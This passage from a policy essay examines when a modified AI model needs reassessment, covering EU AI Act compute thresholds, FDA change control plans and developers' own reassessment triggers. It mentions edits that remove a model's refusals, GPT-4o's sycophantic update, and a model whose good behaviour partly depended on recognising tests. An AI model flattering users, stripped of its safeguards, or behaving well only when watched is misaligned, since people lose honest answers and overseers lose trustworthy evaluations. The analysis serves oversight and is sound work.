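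The threshold still has practical advantages. A modifier can estimate her compute before she starts, without a laboratory or a safety team, and a hobbyist who corrects one date in a model doesn't have to write a copyright policy. The Commission also justifies the threshold by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. If so, the company that releases an open model should assess the risk that others will remove its refusals. The company is at least better placed to test for this than thousands of anonymous modifiers.

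Modifiers who don't know how much compute the original model took, and can't estimate it, use a third of the compute figure at which the law or the guidelines put a model in its class. This gives a threshold of 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for other general-purpose models. For the model in the table, this is about a seventh of the true threshold. If a model was classified because its compute exceeded the figure for its class, the true threshold is always higher than the substitute, so modifiers gain no advantage from not knowing the real compute.

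Companies may also look for ways round the rules. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) collects strategies by which a firm could obey the letter of the Act while defeating its purpose. It cites estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems, which gives firms a motive to avoid it. One historical example is a car that Chrysler designed so that American environmental rules would class it as a light truck. A firm could try something similar by splitting a large modification between several companies so that each share stays below the one-third threshold, although the Commission insists on judging each case individually. The edits most likely to remove a safeguard fall below the threshold without being split.

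### Very different changes under one name

The legal categories are also hard to apply because they don't match the technical ones. Afdideh and colleagues' taxonomy describes each technique by what it changes, why, with what data, for how long, how much of the model it affects and what type of model it suits. Two common techniques, either of which could be a substantial modification, compare as follows on the first five.

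| | Retraining | Low-rank adapter |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The model's parameters | The model's parameters |
| Goal | Correcting for changes in the world since training | Specialising in a task, and saving computation |
| Data | New data as it arrives | A small labelled set |
| How long it lasts | Permanent | Permanent |
| How much of the model | All of it | Part of it, in a removable module |

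An overseer would learn much more from a form with these headings than from "the model was fine-tuned". The form would improve the rationale and the record of the change. But none of its headings covers the change's effects. Two adapters could have identical entries even if only one made the model threaten its users. Afdideh and colleagues state that the taxonomy doesn't decide whether a change needs a new assessment.

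The Act also sets different duties for models and the systems built around them, and it isn't always obvious which one someone has changed. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed hundreds of academic papers and more than 80 official and technical documents and found no consistent boundary between the two. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system adds components such as the interface for inputs and outputs. Under this definition, a word filter is clearly part of the system, but constant steering is harder to classify because it changes the parameters only if the developer stores it as a bias, even though the answers are the same either way. A rule that applied only to changed weights would give developers who wanted less scrutiny a reason to steer at run time.

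### Is it still the same system?

A new assessment makes sense only if the modified system is legally a new system. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, treats this as a question about what makes an artefact the same thing over time. In his account, a system remains the same if it keeps the same purpose, the same list of requirements that define its proper functioning (its "trustworthiness profile"), and the same overall success in meeting them (its "trustworthiness level"). These criteria do not refer to the system's parts.

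His example is a hospital triage system that labels patients as low or high priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease brings in many more elderly patients than the system was designed for. The provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints to reduce differences between age groups, and adds explanations such as "if the patient were ten years older, the priority would have been high". Meanwhile, the hospital's own engineers make further changes that the provider doesn't oversee. Accuracy remains stable, and the provider insists that nothing essential has changed. Many of the clinicians disagree, partly because the explanations for different patients are now so alike that they are useless in conversations with families.

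On Ferrario's account, the clinicians are probably right. The fairness constraints and the explanations change the system's requirements, and the retraining suggests that it was no longer meeting the old ones as well. Unless the provider had planned for these changes, the original system no longer exists, even though its accuracy is the same.

This fits the Act's definition closely, and it explains why the number of changed weights is legally irrelevant. But taken strictly, Ferrario's proposal implies that an improvement would also end a system's existence, because its level would change. The level also combines many requirements into a single figure, so a gain in speed could hide a loss of accuracy for one group of patients, depending on how much importance the provider gives each requirement. A regulator who adopted the proposal would do better to set a separate minimum for each requirement.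 The proposal is conceptual, and Ferrario doesn't claim to have tested it as a compliance procedure.

Ferrario also points out that the Act has no test of its own for whether two systems in use at the same time count as the same system. If twelve hospitals each retrain the same triage tool on their own patients' data, it isn't clear whether the safety evidence from the first covers the other eleven. Choi and colleagues found that a recipe that never failed on one kind of text failed in most runs on another. This is a reason to treat the evidence as covering only the first model until someone has tested the others.

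### Approving a change before it exists

American medical device regulation has the closest thing to a working system for approving changes by their predicted effects. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power in 2022 to authorise a device together with a "predetermined change control plan", and the agency published final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

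1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with acceptance criteria that the modified device has to meet.
3. The impact assessment compares the device with and without each change, weighs benefits against risks, and considers how the changes affect one another and what they add up to.

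If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application, provided it follows the protocol and the device passes its tests. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

Suppose a manufacturer sells software that detects tumours on chest X-rays and wants to retrain it for a new type of scanner. Its protocol might require the retrained version to find at least 92 per cent of tumours and wrongly flag no more than 12 per cent of healthy patients. If the retrained version found 94 per cent of tumours but wrongly flagged 15 per cent of healthy patients, the manufacturer couldn't release it under the plan.

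If the test set has 200 tumours, a score of 94 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 90 per cent, so a careful protocol would require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above 92 per cent. If each update is allowed to be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could lose ten points without failing a test. Comparing every version with the one the FDA originally authorised prevents this.

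Such a plan meets all four criteria to some extent. The description gives a rationale, the list of permitted changes confines the update (though to certain types of change rather than to certain weights), the impact assessment is a forecast, and the protocol gives an inspector something to check. Most of the protection comes from combining the forecast with a test. The manufacturer's prediction that retraining will do no harm becomes a limit that each new version must meet before release, so nobody has to take the prediction on trust. Forecasts like those of Ong and colleagues could help a manufacturer decide what its protocol should test.

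It would be hard to write such a plan for a chatbot. A tumour detector has one task and two main kinds of error, while a language model has more behaviours than anyone can list, and a plan protects only the behaviours it lists. Even for medical devices, the plans are not always informative. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits of past and current submissions that found a persistent lack of transparency and missing technical details. Outsiders need this information to judge a device's reliability or tell what changed.

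### The developers' own rules

Frontier developers have set their own rules for when to reassess a model, based mostly on accumulated progress rather than individual changes. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment when a model's improvement on risk-related tests matched what a fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) would bring, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised their frameworks. These triggers suit gradual gains in ability, but they would not require a reassessment after a quick edit that weakened refusals.

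The European code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, comes closer to a test based on effects. Signatories that develop the most capable models must update their report to the AI Office when further training materially changes a model's capabilities or tendencies. But this depends on someone noticing the change. OpenAI tested the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. It later reported that the standard evaluations looked good and some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy.

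Public documents give little sign that any major developer has justified releasing a model mainly by editing, steering or unlearning. Steering has instead served as a testing tool. In its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic described suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test to see whether its good behaviour depended on them, and misbehaviour increased somewhat. OpenAI used fine-tuning in a similar way before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. It tried to make the model as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for high risk. The modified model was evidence about the original, so OpenAI could make its argument without understanding how the weights differed.

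### Rules about effects and rules about procedure

A rule based on a change's effects applies directly to what regulators want to prevent. It would cover an edit that uses almost no computation but removes a model's refusals, and it would exempt a vast training run that changes nothing important. It also wouldn't need rewriting whenever someone invented a new way to change weights, which happens every few months.

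The rule's weakness is that someone who modifies a model can't know whether it applies to them until they have measured the effects of the change, and for a small firm, measuring them may be most of the cost. A provider may also overlook the one behaviour that changed, or deliberately choose tests that the model passes.

Rules based on procedure are easier to follow and enforce. A company knows before it starts whether it will exceed a compute threshold or depart from an approved plan, and an inspector can often confirm this from records. Such rules can also catch unforeseen effects, because a broad set of tests required for every changed model will sometimes find a problem where the modifier saw no reason to look. But a procedure can be the wrong one. The compute threshold, for example, is a poor proxy for a change's effect.

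The two kinds of rule seem to work best in sequence, with the procedural rule determining who must test and the rule about effects determining what may be released. For a company that offers a model to the public, the trigger for testing could be any change to the stored weights, which a hash of the files would reveal. The company would then run a fixed set of tests on the old and new versions, including some that the regulator chose after receiving the hash. A full reassessment would follow only if a result moved by more than a stated amount. The railway company would have to run these tests even after correcting one address, but a few thousand automated questions would take less time than its staff spent finding out why passengers were going to the harbour for refunds.
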